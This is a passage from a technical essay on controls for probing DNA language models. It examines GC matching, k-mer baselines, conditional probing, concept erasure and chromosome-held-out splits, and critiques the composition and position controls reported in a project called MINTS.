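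They used two sets of negatives. Both had the same distribution across chromosomes as the binding sites, and one also had the same GC distribution. To build the GC-matched set, they drew random regions on each chromosome and kept those with a GC content similar to that of a binding site. They then removed the matched sites from the search and repeated the process until every site had a matching region.

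Classifiers that used only the DNA sequence had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84 with the unmatched negatives and 0.58 to 0.66 with the GC-matched negatives. Classifiers that used the DNA's three-dimensional shape, predicted from the sequence, fell from 0.67–0.78 to 0.56–0.60. Much of the apparent signal was evidently GC content. Martínez-García and colleagues conclude that sequence alone is a weak predictor of where the enzyme binds. They don't report a GC-only score for the matched set, so imperfect matching may still account for some of the remaining 0.58 to 0.66.

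Matching also raised the AUROC of classifiers that used only methylation from 0.73–0.76 to 0.78–0.81. The GC-rich regions used as matched negatives carried more methylation than the binding sites. Equalising one property can increase the difference in another, so researchers should compare the matched classes on other properties that might predict the label.

In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, matching on composition removed the effect. The test compared promoters with helper elements in the correct positions to versions with those elements scrambled. None of the five DNA models distinguished the two; scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

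But negatives with exactly the right GC content can also make a task easier. Piroozeh, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Prediction of DNA Replication Origins in S. Cerevisiae*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, fine-tuned the original DNABERT to recognise replication origins, the places where a cell starts to copy its DNA. They used confirmed yeast origins as positives and built four balanced datasets. The poster by Piroozeh and colleagues gives these results:

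| Negatives | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random pieces of the genome | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Sequences around inactive copies of the origin motif | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Origins with their letters shuffled | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Origins with blocks of five letters shuffled | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Since shuffling preserves GC content, a GC-only probe would score exactly 0.5 on the last two datasets. Yet the model scored 0.96 on one of them, the highest of the four, probably because fully shuffled DNA lacks the short patterns found in any real genome. A GC-only score of 0.5 rules out GC content as the explanation, but not other differences such as these short patterns.

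The dataset with inactive motif copies is a more specific test because both classes contain the motif, so detecting it is not enough to separate them. *DeePromoter*, which presents a promoter classifier, similarly argues that if the negatives are random pieces of the genome, a model can score well by detecting a TATA box in the usual place, but then mistakes other sequences with that motif for promoters.

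### Matching the test set or the training set

A probe trained on unmatched data learns to use GC content. If the researcher matches only the test set, the probe still gives GC-rich sequences higher scores, but GC content no longer predicts the label there. Its effect on the scores becomes noise that partly hides whatever else the probe has learned.

The size of this effect follows from the earlier model, in which the probe combines GC content with one independent signal. Let d₁ be the separation that GC content provides and d₂ the separation from the other signal. The best combination for the original data weights each signal by its separation. On test negatives with the promoters' GC distribution, only the second signal still separates the classes, but the variation from both remains:

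d = d₂² / √(d₁² + d₂²)

For promoters without a TATA box, the MINTS scores imply d₁ ≈ 1.89 and d₂ ≈ 1.09, which gives an expected AUROC of about 0.65 on a matched test set. If the researcher also matched the training set, the new probe would learn to ignore GC content and would reach about 0.78. Matching the test set alone therefore shows how well the existing probe works without the GC cue. Measuring how much information the activations contain beyond GC content requires matching both sets, as Martínez-García and colleagues did by using the same matched data for training and testing.

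In *A genome language model for mapping DNA replication origins*, a January 2026 preprint, Pfuderer, Berkemeier and colleagues fine-tuned DNABERT-2 on human replication origins. They matched half of the training negatives on GC content, but none of the test negatives. Their model had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for a logistic regression on GC content and the number of G-quadruplex motifs (G-rich patterns that can fold into a four-stranded structure).

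The half-matched training set probably reduced the benefit of relying on GC content. The test scores can't show by how much, because GC content still predicts the label in the test set, and the predicted probabilities rise with it (a rank correlation of 0.68). The gap between 0.89 and 0.96 is still considerable, since under the normal model an independent second signal would need an AUROC of about 0.89 on its own to produce it. The natural next step would be to use a GC-matched test set.

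### The matched scores in MINTS

The README on Ecosyste.ms calls this control "GC-matched test negatives", so the author matched the test set and kept the original probes. The table compares the reported scores with those the formula above predicts for properly matched test negatives.

| Task | Original test set | Reported "GC-matched" score | Predicted after real matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters with a TATA box | 0.9137 | 0.9137 | 0.58 |
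| Promoters without a TATA box | 0.9383 | 0.9383 | 0.65 |
| Splice donors | 0.8954 | 0.8944 | 0.87 |
| Splice acceptors | 0.8847 | 0.8838 | 0.86 |

The predictions depend on a crude model and shouldn't be taken as estimates of the true values. But the promoter scores did not change to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the matching had removed many sequences. In the small TATA test set, removing just one negative that scores below every promoter would lower the AUROC by 0.0008, if the classes are equal in size.

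The author's own comparison supports the same conclusion. According to the README, the promoter probes score between 0.0181 and 0.0296 above GC content alone on the matched sets. Subtracting these margins from the probe scores gives GC-only scores of about 0.896 and 0.909, practically the same as on the full test sets, although matching should have brought them to about 0.5. For splice sites, the stated margin of about 0.25 implies a GC-only score of roughly 0.64, also nearly unchanged.

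So the matching appears to have left the test sets almost unchanged. The most likely cause is that the classes were balanced and the nearest-neighbour matching had no tolerance. If one class were slightly larger in the splice tasks, the matching would have dropped only the surplus, which would explain the small changes there. A very wide tolerance could have a similar effect. The README gives the file for this control (src/probing.py) but not the matching rule, so the cause is an inference. The evidence that GC content still predicts the label doesn't depend on it.

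The number of sequences left after matching would also have revealed the problem. The overlap formula suggests that close matching within the test set would keep only about 40 of the roughly 106 promoters with a TATA box, and about 240 of the roughly 686 without one. Even on the splice tasks, matching would discard about a fifth of the positives. A README that listed the size of each matched set and its GC-only score would let readers check for this problem.

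This control therefore adds no evidence about the promoter probes, and the author is still right to be cautious about them. The conclusion about splice sites probably holds, since real matching would be unlikely to lower the scores much.

### Training in one GC range and testing in another

For a GC shift, the researcher sorts the sequences by GC content, trains a probe on one part of the range and tests it on another. If the probe's rule for recognising promoters works regardless of GC content, it should also work on the part used for testing. MINTS reports a range of scores for each task.

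| Task | Original score | GC-shift scores | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters with a TATA box | 0.9137 | 0.6182–0.8030 | 0.11–0.30 |
| Promoters without a TATA box | 0.9383 | 0.6312–0.8368 | 0.10–0.31 |
| Splice donors | 0.8954 | 0.8432–0.8669 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Splice acceptors | 0.8847 | 0.8573–0.8580 | 0.03 |

The README doesn't give the boundaries between the GC ranges. The two ends of each range of scores may come from training on GC-poor sequences and testing on GC-rich ones, and from the reverse. A fall in the promoter scores can have several causes, so it doesn't prove that the probes depend on GC content.

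The GC cue gets weaker when the test sequences cover a narrower range of GC content, even if the probe's rule is correct there. Splitting the worked example's data halfway between the class means lowers the score from GC content alone from 0.91 to about 0.78 within either half. Adding the independent signal estimated for promoters without a TATA box would bring a probe to about 0.86. The higher of the two GC-shift scores on that task, 0.8368, is only slightly below this, so the narrower range could account for most of that fall. The lower score, 0.6312, is too far below 0.86 for the narrower range to explain.

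The test is designed to detect a fall in AUROC caused by extrapolation. A probe trained on GC-rich sequences might learn to recognise CpG islands, which many GC-poor promoters lack, and its weights would then be wrong for GC-poor sequences. Adding the same amount to every score would not lower the AUROC, so the fall has to come from the probe ranking sequences within the test range less accurately.

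Some GC ranges may also be harder for any probe to classify. GC-rich negatives include exons and CpG islands without a promoter, which resemble promoters more than an average piece of the genome does. These sequences would be hard to classify even for a probe trained on them.

Finally, the probe has fewer examples to learn from. Splitting the TATA dataset in half by GC content would leave about 2,500 training sequences in each half. Under the normal model, only about 470 in the GC-poor half would be promoters, which is few for fitting 768 weights. In the test set, the GC-poor half would contain only about 20 promoters and the GC-rich half only about 20 non-promoters, so chance alone could move either score considerably.

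To measure how much performance a probe loses when it extrapolates to a new GC range, the researcher needs a comparison probe trained and tested within that range. For a probe trained on GC-poor sequences and tested on GC-rich ones, the comparison probe is trained on GC-rich sequences, with the same number of positives and negatives, and both are scored on the same held-out GC-rich sequences. The weaker GC cue, the difficulty of the range and the size of the training set then affect both probes equally, so the difference between their scores is the drop in performance caused by moving from one range to the other.

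Two more runs would help separate the causes of the remaining drop in performance. A probe given only GC content, run within the restricted range, shows how well GC still predicts the label there. A probe trained on a random sample of the full dataset, the same size as the restricted set, shows the effect of having fewer examples.

The MINTS control table contains no within-range scores, so it can't show how much of the drop on promoters comes from extrapolation. This matters less for the splice tasks, where all causes combined lowered the scores by at most 0.05. Unless an easier test range offset a larger loss, the splice-site probes depend very little on the GC range of their training data.

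## Composition beyond GC content

The splice-site probes in MINTS score about 0.24 AUROC higher than GC content alone. In the README on Ecosyste.ms, the author takes this as support for a signal beyond simple composition. But a probe can pass every GC control and still rely on some other aspect of sequence composition.

### Equal GC content, different sequences

Compare two strings of twelve letters:

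ACGTACGTACGT

AGCTAGCTAGCT

Each string has three As, three Cs, three Gs and three Ts, so both have a GC content of 50%. The only dinucleotide (pair of neighbouring letters) they share is TA, and they have no six-letter subsequence in common. CG appears three times in the first string and never in the second, so a classifier can separate them perfectly by counting CGs but not by using GC content.

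Real promoters also differ from other DNA in how many CpGs they contain at a given GC content. A 300-base sequence with 60% GC, split evenly between G and C, would have about 27 CpGs by chance. A CpG island of that length and composition has more than 16, and methylated DNA with the same GC content usually has far fewer. So a probe could still use CpG counts to distinguish promoters from negatives, even if their GC content matched perfectly.

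Splice acceptors have their own compositional signal because the end of an intron usually contains a stretch rich in C and T. GC content increases with C but not with T, so it mostly doesn't capture this signal.

### The k-mer baseline

A k-mer is a subsequence of length k. There are 4ᵏ possible k-mers, which gives 16 dinucleotides, 256 4-mers and 4,096 6-mers. For the k-mer baseline, the researcher slides a window of k letters along each sequence, counts how often each k-mer occurs, divides by the number of windows and trains a classifier on the resulting 4ᵏ frequencies. GC content is a weighted sum of these frequencies, apart from a small effect at the ends of the sequence, so the k-mer baseline includes the GC-only probe as a special case.

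With k = 6 the baseline also includes some real motifs, such as TATAAA and GTAAGT. Human introns often begin with GTAAGT, but the frequencies don't record location, so the baseline can't distinguish a GTAAGT at the splice site from a chance copy 200 bases away. A given 6-mer turns up by chance in roughly one of every seven 600-base windows.

If a classifier does better with a DNA model's activations than with 6-mer frequencies, the activations offer it something the frequencies don't, such as the position of a motif, the spacing between two motifs or a longer pattern. If it does worse, the model may still represent motifs, but its activations are less useful to the classifier than simple 6-mer counts.

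### Five models against 6-mer counts

Civale and colleagues made this comparison for five DNA models on 57 classification datasets, which cover promoters, enhancers, splice sites, protein binding, and chemical marks on DNA and on the proteins that package it. They averaged each frozen model's final-layer activations and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the averages. They trained another on the 6-mer frequencies.

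Their measure is the MCC, which is the correlation between the true and the predicted labels. With TP and TN for the numbers of correctly classified positives and negatives, and FP and FN for the false positives and false negatives, it is

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

If the classes are equal in size and the classifier makes the same number of errors in each, the MCC is twice the accuracy, minus 1. A difference of 0.07 in MCC is then a difference of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy.

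| Model | Datasets where 6-mers alone beat the model | Mean change in MCC from adding the model to the 6-mers | Datasets improved by adding it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NTv3 (650 million parameters) | 13 | +0.072 | 46 |
| Caduceus | 26 | +0.022 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | −0.016 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | −0.034 | 18 |
| Evo 2 (1 billion parameters) | 52 | −0.075 | 8 |

NTv3, a recent version of Nucleotide Transformer, was the only model that clearly outperformed the 6-mer counts. Its mean MCC was 0.562, compared with 0.500 for the counts and 0.427 for DNABERT-2.

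The size of the 6-mer table doesn't explain DNABERT-2's poor result, since 4-mers, with only 256 features, beat it on 52 datasets, more than 6-mers did. The choice of classifier doesn't explain it either, since DNABERT-2 still trailed the 6-mers by an average of 0.078 with a regularised logistic regression, the kind of probe MINTS uses. Using the vector of a special summary token, CLS, instead of the average token vector raised DNABERT-2's mean MCC from 0.428 to 0.463, but it still trailed the 6-mers by 0.047 on the 54 datasets that allowed the comparison.

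On other tasks, a frozen model can outperform a k-mer baseline. In *MINA*, a version of Nucleotide Transformer assigned 3,244 human genes to five protein families from their coding sequences. It reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the families) of 0.828, while a 4-mer baseline reached 0.672. A k-mer baseline's score on one task is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

### Adding activations to a baseline

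The table's last two columns come from the test that joins a model's activations to the 6-mer frequencies. Civale and colleagues trained a random forest on the combination and subtracted the MCC of the 6-mers alone:

change = MCC(6-mers and activations) − MCC(6-mers)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed the general form of this test for language models. The more common method, which they call baselined probing, trains one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtracts the scores. MINTS's margins over GC content are calculated this way. In an extreme case that Hewitt and colleagues describe, the activations encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Because most words are unambiguous, the activations would score below a baseline that uses word identity, even though they contain exactly the information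 the baseline lacks. Conditional probing instead compares a probe trained on the baseline with one trained on both the baseline and the activations, so the difference in scores measures what the activations add.

If the score is the log loss, the difference estimates

H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, Z)

where Y is the label, B the baseline, Z the activations, and H the lowest average log loss that any probe of the chosen type can reach. Because H is restricted to one type of probe, the difference measures how much the model has made available to, say, a linear classifier that also has the baseline.

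Baselined probing and conditional probing can lead to different conclusions. In the text model RoBERTa, baselined probing suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing and found that only the information already available at the input layer fades, while the rest persists much deeper into the network.

Adding NTv3's activations to the 6-mer counts improved the random forest's score on 46 of 57 datasets. The gain could still come from information in the counts, because NTv3 may have computed a nonlinear function of them that the random forest couldn't learn.

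The negative average for DNABERT-2 may partly reflect the classifier. A random forest considers only a random subset of the inputs at each branch of a tree, so 768 uninformative numbers can crowd out useful counts, whereas an ideal classifier would ignore them. The result shows that this random forest, with these training sets, gained nothing on average from DNABERT-2, although it did gain on 18 datasets. Civale and colleagues took the 6-mer scores from earlier benchmark records without refitting all of them, but a second run with different settings gave almost the same averages, +0.071 for NTv3 and −0.035 for DNABERT-2.

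A logistic probe may make little use of k-mer frequencies unless the researcher first rescales all inputs to the same variance. One occurrence of a 6-mer in a 300-base sequence gives a frequency of about 0.003, so the probe can use it only with a very large weight, which regularisation penalises. If the probe underuses the k-mers, the activations will seem to add more than they do.

### Splitting the activations in two

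Civale and colleagues also tried to separate the part of the activations that 6-mer frequencies can account for from the rest. Let K be the table of frequencies, with one row per sequence, and X the table of activations. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, finds the matrix W that minimises

‖X − KW‖² + α‖W‖²

on the training sequences. On new sequences, the predicted part is X̂ = KW and the ridge residual is E = X − X̂. For activation j, the share of variance that the map explains is

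R²ⱼ = 1 − Σᵢ (Xᵢⱼ − X̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σᵢ (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ⱼ)²

where i runs over the new sequences and X̄ⱼ is the mean of activation j. The figures of 0.75 for HyenaDNA and 0.19 for DNABERT-2 in the first section are averages of these values over all activations, with the median then taken over datasets. The other models had 0.71 (Caduceus), 0.51 (NTv3) and 0.17 (Evo 2).

The counts explain little of DNABERT-2's activations, but a classifier given only the part they predict did about as well as one given the full activations, or better. Most of the residual therefore seems to be of little use for these tasks, and its size is a poor basis for comparing how much the five models have learned beyond composition.

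As in the first section, the residual may be noise or a nonlinear function of the counts. The average R² also weights every activation equally, so it isn't the share of the total variance explained. The ridge penalty shrinks the prediction, which leaves some of the linear signal from the counts in the residual. Civale and colleagues therefore treat the decomposition as a diagnostic and give priority to the test that adds the activations to the counts.

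### Shuffles that keep every 6-mer

If a model's useful information lies in sequence order beyond 6-mers, rearranging the sequence while preserving its 6-mer counts should lower the probe's score. Shuffling single letters, as researchers did in some earlier examples, can't test this because it also destroys the short patterns.

A sequence can be rearranged without changing its dinucleotide counts. For example, ACAGA and AGACA each contain AC, CA, AG and GA once, and swapping the letters between the As turns one string into the other. Similarly, where a five-letter word occurs three times in a sequence, swapping the two stretches between its occurrences leaves all 6-mer counts unchanged. Civale and colleagues made three random rearrangements of this general kind for each sequence, using a graph whose nodes are the five-letter words.

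They then tested two logistic probes. The first was trained on the original sequences, so its score could fall simply because the shuffled sequences differ from its training data. They therefore trained the second on shuffled sequences.

| Model | Mean fall in MCC, original probe | Mean fall in MCC, retrained probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| NTv3 | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

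With retraining, DNABERT-2's score barely fell when the order changed. NTv3's score fell by 0.066 more (95% confidence interval 0.044 to 0.090). HyenaDNA's score depends somewhat on order, but adding its activations to the 6-mer counts didn't help on average. A model can therefore be sensitive to order without being useful beyond those counts.

The drops probably understate the role of order, because some sequences can hardly be rearranged. A random 70-base sequence has only about two pairs of matching 5-mers, so often no other arrangement has the same 6-mers. Civale and colleagues left such sequences unchanged, and three of the datasets consist of 70-base promoter sequences. The shuffles also can't separate the effect of where motifs are from the effect of how they are arranged relative to one another, because they change both.

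The study covers only final layers, so it may miss splice-site information that is easier to recover from earlier ones. All its datasets come from one benchmark, and Civale and colleagues used the benchmark's own training and test splits, which may contain overlapping stretches of the genome. The study doesn't test fine-tuned models or k-mer features that include position.

### The splice sites in MINTS

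These results make the splice-site claim in MINTS less secure than the GC controls suggest. The benchmark that Civale and colleagues used has donor and acceptor tasks too:

| Task | Best k-mers | DNABERT-2 | NTv3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Splice donors | 0.462 | 0.384 | 0.782 |
| Splice acceptors | 0.453 | 0.392 | 0.790 |

The figures are MCCs, and the k-mer column shows the best result among k = 4, 5 and 6, chosen after the results were known. Under the normal model from the earlier sections, an MCC of 0.46 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81, well above the GC-only scores on the MINTS splice tasks. If k-mers did as well on the MINTS data as on this benchmark, DNABERT-2's lead would shrink from about 0.24 to 0.08 or 0.09.

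That estimate could easily be wrong, because the two sets of splice data may not be the same. The MINTS accuracies correspond to MCCs of about 0.65 and 0.62, far above the 0.38 and 0.39 that Civale and colleagues measured for the same model, possibly because the MINTS negatives are easier to recognise. If so, k-mers would probably also score higher on the MINTS data, and the lead would be even smaller. On the only splice tasks where both scores come from the same study, DNABERT-2 scored lower than the k-mers.

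It remains unclear whether the probes' advantage over GC content comes from the exact bases around the splice site, or from the C- and T-rich stretch before acceptors and the 6-mers typical of exons. NTv3's scores show that a frozen model can do far better than counts on such tasks, but not that DNABERT-2 does.

The missing control would take little compute. It requires counting the 6-mers in the existing training and test sequences, fitting one logistic regression to those counts, and fitting another to the counts together with the stored activations. A first run with the 16 dinucleotides would show how much of the gap between GC content and the probe disappears with very few extra features.

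### Matched controls and raw sequence

Another approach is to build the compositional control into the dataset. *DART-Eval* (Patel, Singhal and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 2.3 million candidate regulatory elements from the human genome, all 350 bases long, with a shuffled copy that has the same dinucleotide frequencies, so neither GC content nor the number of CpGs can separate the two classes.

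DNABERT-2 assigned a higher likelihood to the real element in 87.6% of pairs without any training on the task, so it has learned something about real DNA beyond dinucleotides. For the supervised test, Patel and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, on the frozen final-layer vectors of all tokens. This network classified 84.7% of the sequences correctly. A similar network trained from scratch on the raw letters classified 84.6% correctly, so DNABERT-2's activations gave the classifier practically no advantage.

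Dinucleotide shuffling preserves dinucleotide composition but not 6-mer composition, so a classifier can score well by recognising the shuffled copies as artificial, as the previous section showed with fully shuffled replication origins. Separating real sequences from dinucleotide-shuffled negatives is therefore weaker evidence than beating a 6-mer baseline on real negatives.

Patel and colleagues also inserted the binding motifs of 1,443 proteins into neutral backgrounds and compared them with shuffled versions of the same motifs. The models assigned higher likelihoods to most of the real motifs than to the shuffled ones. But for the vast majority of motifs, the real version shifted the averaged final-layer activations further from those of the plain background in only 40% to 60% of cases. A trained probe could still do better, since it can use the direction of the shift as well as its size.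 Still, the result is consistent with the concern that averaging obscures short motifs.

Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, also compared frozen models with raw sequence. They used one-hot inputs, which represent each base as a 1 and three 0s. In one task, a convolutional network predicted how strongly 230-base sequences activate a gene in two human cell types. It generally did better with one-hot inputs than with the activations of pretrained models, except for a model that Tang and colleagues had trained themselves on the human genome. On ten protein-binding datasets, one-hot inputs again modestly outperformed DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer.

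A one-hot baseline tests what pretraining contributes, but it doesn't test composition, because the network can learn motifs from the labels. To test composition, Tang and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the 16 dinucleotide frequencies. On the binding tasks, it did about as well as the same kind of network trained on the CLS token of Nucleotide Transformer, except for CTCF, whose motif is unusually long and distinctive. Dinucleotide frequencies can therefore be enough to largely solve a task about where a specific protein binds.

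Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, found a similar pattern with attribution methods, which score how much each base contributes to a prediction. They trained classifiers based on three DNA models to recognise the binding sites of five proteins. They chose two of these proteins to test for compositional bias: SP1, which binds in GC-rich DNA, and TBP, which binds the TATA box. For CTCF, the region with the highest attribution in NTv3 typically covered more than half of the true motif. For SP1 and TBP, it almost never overlapped the true site, whichever of the five attribution methods they used. Masking the highest-scoring bases also barely changed the predictions for these two proteins. Both results would be expected if the classifiers relied on composition spread over the whole sequence. The attribution methods may also have failed, since they often disagreed on the same prediction.

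### Erasing GC content from the activations

Concept erasure removes the baseline from the activations before the researcher trains a new probe on what is left, whereas conditional probing adds the baseline to them. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a formula that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a given property while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every activation has zero covariance with the property. For a binary property, this means both groups have the same average activations.

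For a single number such as GC content, the formula becomes quite simple. Let c be the list of covariances between GC content and each of the 768 activations. Let ĝ(z) be the best linear prediction of GC content from the activations z, with mean ḡ. The erased activations are then

r(z) = z − c (ĝ(z) − ḡ) / Var(ĝ)

The researcher predicts a sequence's GC content from its activations, then subtracts a multiple of c that depends on how far the prediction is from the average.

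c contains more than GC content. Promoters are richer in GC than other DNA, so any activation that responds to promoters, for whatever reason, also covaries with GC content. Even a pure motif detector would contribute to c, and erasure would damage the detector. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) notes that if two directions have a cosine of ρ, projecting out one leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, which is only 36% when the cosine is 0.8.

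*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the label and the erased property are associated. Suppose that 80% of GC-rich sequences and 20% of GC-poor ones are promoters. A perfect motif detector scores every promoter 1 and everything else 0, so its average score is 0.8 in the GC-rich group and 0.2 in the GC-poor group. Erasure must make these averages equal, for example by lowering every GC-rich score by 0.6. A GC-rich promoter then scores 0.4, which is closer to the score of a GC-poor non-promoter (0) than to that of a GC-poor promoter (1).

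Pairs of a GC-rich promoter and a GC-poor non-promoter make up 64% of the pairs in the AUROC. The formula of He and colleagues predicts that, for a more realistic detector with an AUROC of 0.95 in every type of pair, the AUROC would fall to about 0.74 on these pairs and about 0.82 overall. The fall would look like evidence that the detector used GC content, although it never did.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose an eraser that keeps the covariance between the activations and the label unchanged. They also prove that this makes no difference when the researcher trains a new linear probe without regularisation, because all erasers that remove the same direction then lead to the same predictions. Their eraser is more useful when the classifier stays fixed, or when regularisation makes the scale of the activations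 matter.

He and colleagues instead calculate the covariances with the unwanted property separately among the positives and among the negatives, and erase only those. Among promoters alone, a motif detector that ignores GC content has no covariance with it, so this method would leave the detector intact. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the erased property was the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. The method recovered most of the accuracy that linear probes had lost under ordinary erasure. They haven't tested it on DNA, and since it handles properties with two values, GC content would have to be split into high and low.

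Even this version, like GC matching, would remove the part of promoter biology that depends on GC content, and it would leave every other kind of composition in place. Erasing all 4,096 6-mer frequencies isn't an option, because their covariances could span all 768 dimensions of DNABERT-2's activations and leave nothing to probe. Adding the activations to the k-mer counts is the more practical test.

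## Position in the genome and position in the sequence

"Position" can mean where a sequence lies in the genome or where a feature lies within the sequence. Either can let a probe predict a label without relying on the biology under study, and the two need different controls.

### Where a sequence comes from

Genes are dense in some stretches of a chromosome and sparse in others. Suppose a dataset covers a chromosome evenly, and promoters make up 70% of the sequences in one half but only 30% in the other. A classifier that knows only the half can already do fairly well. For any yes-or-no feature,

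AUROC = 0.5 + (q₁ − q₀) / 2

where q₁ is the share of positives that have the feature and q₀ the share of negatives. Here 70% of the promoters and 30% of the negatives lie in the gene-rich half, so the AUROC is 0.70.

DNABERT-2 receives DNA sequence without genomic coordinates, so a probe on its activations can exploit location only through the sequence. It can do this through regional variation in GC content, which the GC controls cover, or through overlap between the training and test sets. For example, some genes have two alternative splice donors five bases apart. Their 600-base windows share 595 bases, and both are positives. If a random split puts one window in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can label the test window correctly just because it was trained on nearly the same sequence.

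A linear probe can memorise less in this way than a large network. In linear regression without regularisation, a training example's label has an average weight of p/n in its own prediction, where p is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of training examples. With 769 parameters, this weight is about 15% for the 5,062 TATA training sequences in MINTS and 2.6% for the 30,000 in each of the other tasks. Logistic regression should behave similarly, so near-duplicates would distort the results most on the TATA task.

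Searching only for exact duplicates can miss overlap between training and test sequences. *Rethinking Genomic Modeling Through Optical Character Recognition* (2026) reports that only 12 of 4,297 test sequences in one of its tasks appeared whole in the training data. It deliberately excludes partial matches because they are common even between biologically distinct regions. But this criterion would also exclude a match between two equally long windows that start one base apart.

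### The position-only probe

The position-only probe, which gets no letters or activations, can use features such as the chromosome, the start coordinate, the strand and the distance from the end of the chromosome.

The encoding of the chromosome affects what the probe can learn. With a separate yes-or-no feature for each chromosome, the probe can learn that chromosome 19, which is unusually dense in genes, has many promoters, but it learns nothing about chromosomes missing from the training set. A single number from 1 to 22 lets the probe extrapolate to unseen chromosomes, but its predictions then depend on an order that has little biological meaning.

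A score near 0.5 leaves several explanations open. As with GC content, logistic regression would miss a pattern that doesn't simply rise or fall, such as promoters concentrated in the middle of a chromosome, unless the researcher sorted the coordinates into bins. Coordinates of any kind can't capture homology, which is sequence similarity due to common ancestry, because two nearly identical genes on different chromosomes have unrelated coordinates. They also don't show where a splice site is within the window, since they describe the window as a whole.

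### Holding out whole chromosomes

In a chromosome-held-out split, all sequences from certain chromosomes go into the test set, so no test window can overlap a training window.

In *LOCO-EPI*, Tahir, Khan and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. Using data from six human cell lines, they trained a convolutional network to predict from both sequences whether a promoter interacts with a given enhancer, a stretch of DNA that can raise a gene's activity from far away. With random splits, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95. They then trained the network 23 times for each cell line, testing it each time on a chromosome left out of training. They report AUCs of 0.46 to 0.54, close to guessing. Practically all of the network's apparent skill had come from having pairs from the same genomic regions in both the training and test sets.

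On some individual chromosomes, the network's AUC was far below 0.5. On chromosome 21, it was 0.09 in one cell line and 0.69 in another. These test sets contained only 341 and 395 pairs, and fewer than 20 in each would be interacting if the proportion matched the rest of the data, so chance could explain some of the difference. But Tahir and colleagues also tested a network with 5-mer counts as additional inputs, and its AUCs on the same two sets were 0.16 and 0.96. The patterns both networks learned in training seem to have ranked interacting pairs mostly below non-interacting ones in the first cell line and mostly above them in the second.

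Adding 5-mer counts raised the median AUC by 7 to 10 percentage points in every cell line. Composition evidently remains predictive across chromosomes, so a chromosome split can't replace the composition controls.

The split also applies only to the probe's labelled data, so a DNA model's pretraining data may include the test chromosomes, although without the labels.

### Scores below chance in MINTS

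The README on Ecosyste.ms gives a position-only AUROC for each task, but it doesn't list the probe's features. The author concludes that position doesn't explain the results. All four scores are below 0.5, and the question is whether this could be due to chance.

If position had no relation to the label, the AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives in the test set. The table assumes that the two classes are equal in size.

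| Task | Position-only AUROC | Standard error at chance | Standard errors below 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters with a TATA box | 0.4136 | 0.040 | 2.2 |
| Promoters without a TATA box | 0.3865 | 0.016 | 7.3 |
| Splice donors | 0.4414 | 0.011 | 5.6 |
| Splice acceptors | 0.4461 | 0.011 | 5.1 |

Three of the four scores are at least five standard errors below 0.5. The README doesn't state the class balance, but even with nine negatives for every positive, those three scores would be more than three standard errors below chance. The standard error formula treats the sequences as independent, but neighbours on a chromosome tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. Resampling by chromosome would account for this.

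A score well below 0.5 means that position and label are related in the test set, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe learned. Reversing the ranking for promoters without a TATA box would give an AUROC of 0.61. The author is right that this probe can't account for an activation score of 0.94, but the phrase "does not explain the result" could lead a reader to overlook that position predicts the label to some degree.

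A coordinate trend can easily reverse between chromosomes. Human chromosomes range from about 47 million to 248 million bases, and several short ones are dense in genes. In a training set that pools many chromosomes, promoters will therefore tend to have lower start coordinates than random pieces of the genome, which come mostly from the long chromosomes. On chromosome 21, however, the genes are concentrated towards the high-coordinate end. If its promoters were spread evenly between 25 and 45 million and the negatives between 5 and 45 million, a probe that had learned to favour low coordinates would have an AUROC of 0.25 on that chromosome.

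Chromosome numbers could have a similar effect. Chromosomes 16, 17, 19 and 22 are dense in genes, so a probe might learn to associate high numbers with splice sites and score chromosome 21 above chromosome 20. But chromosome 21 has few genes for its length. If 30% of the positives in the test set and 40% of the negatives came from it, the AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.3 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.45, close to the splice scores in MINTS.

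Both accounts are inferences, and they require the test set to come from separate chromosomes. Dalla-Torre and colleagues reserved chromosomes 20 and 21 for testing in the original benchmark, and the only sequence name in the README begins with "chr20". The low scores are also evidence against a random split. In a random split, any real trend would hold in both sets and push the score above 0.5. If there were no trend, chance differences in the training and test sets would point in opposite directions, because they cancel out over the whole dataset, but this would usually lower the score by only about one standard error.

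A programming error remains possible, such as reversed labels or coordinates read differently from the training and test files. A researcher can check for this by listing the chromosomes and counting the classes in each file, then refitting the position-only probe with each training chromosome held out in turn. If those scores fall on both sides of 0.5, a reversal on the test chromosomes is plausible. If they are all well above 0.5, the test files need further checking.

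### Related sequences on different chromosomes

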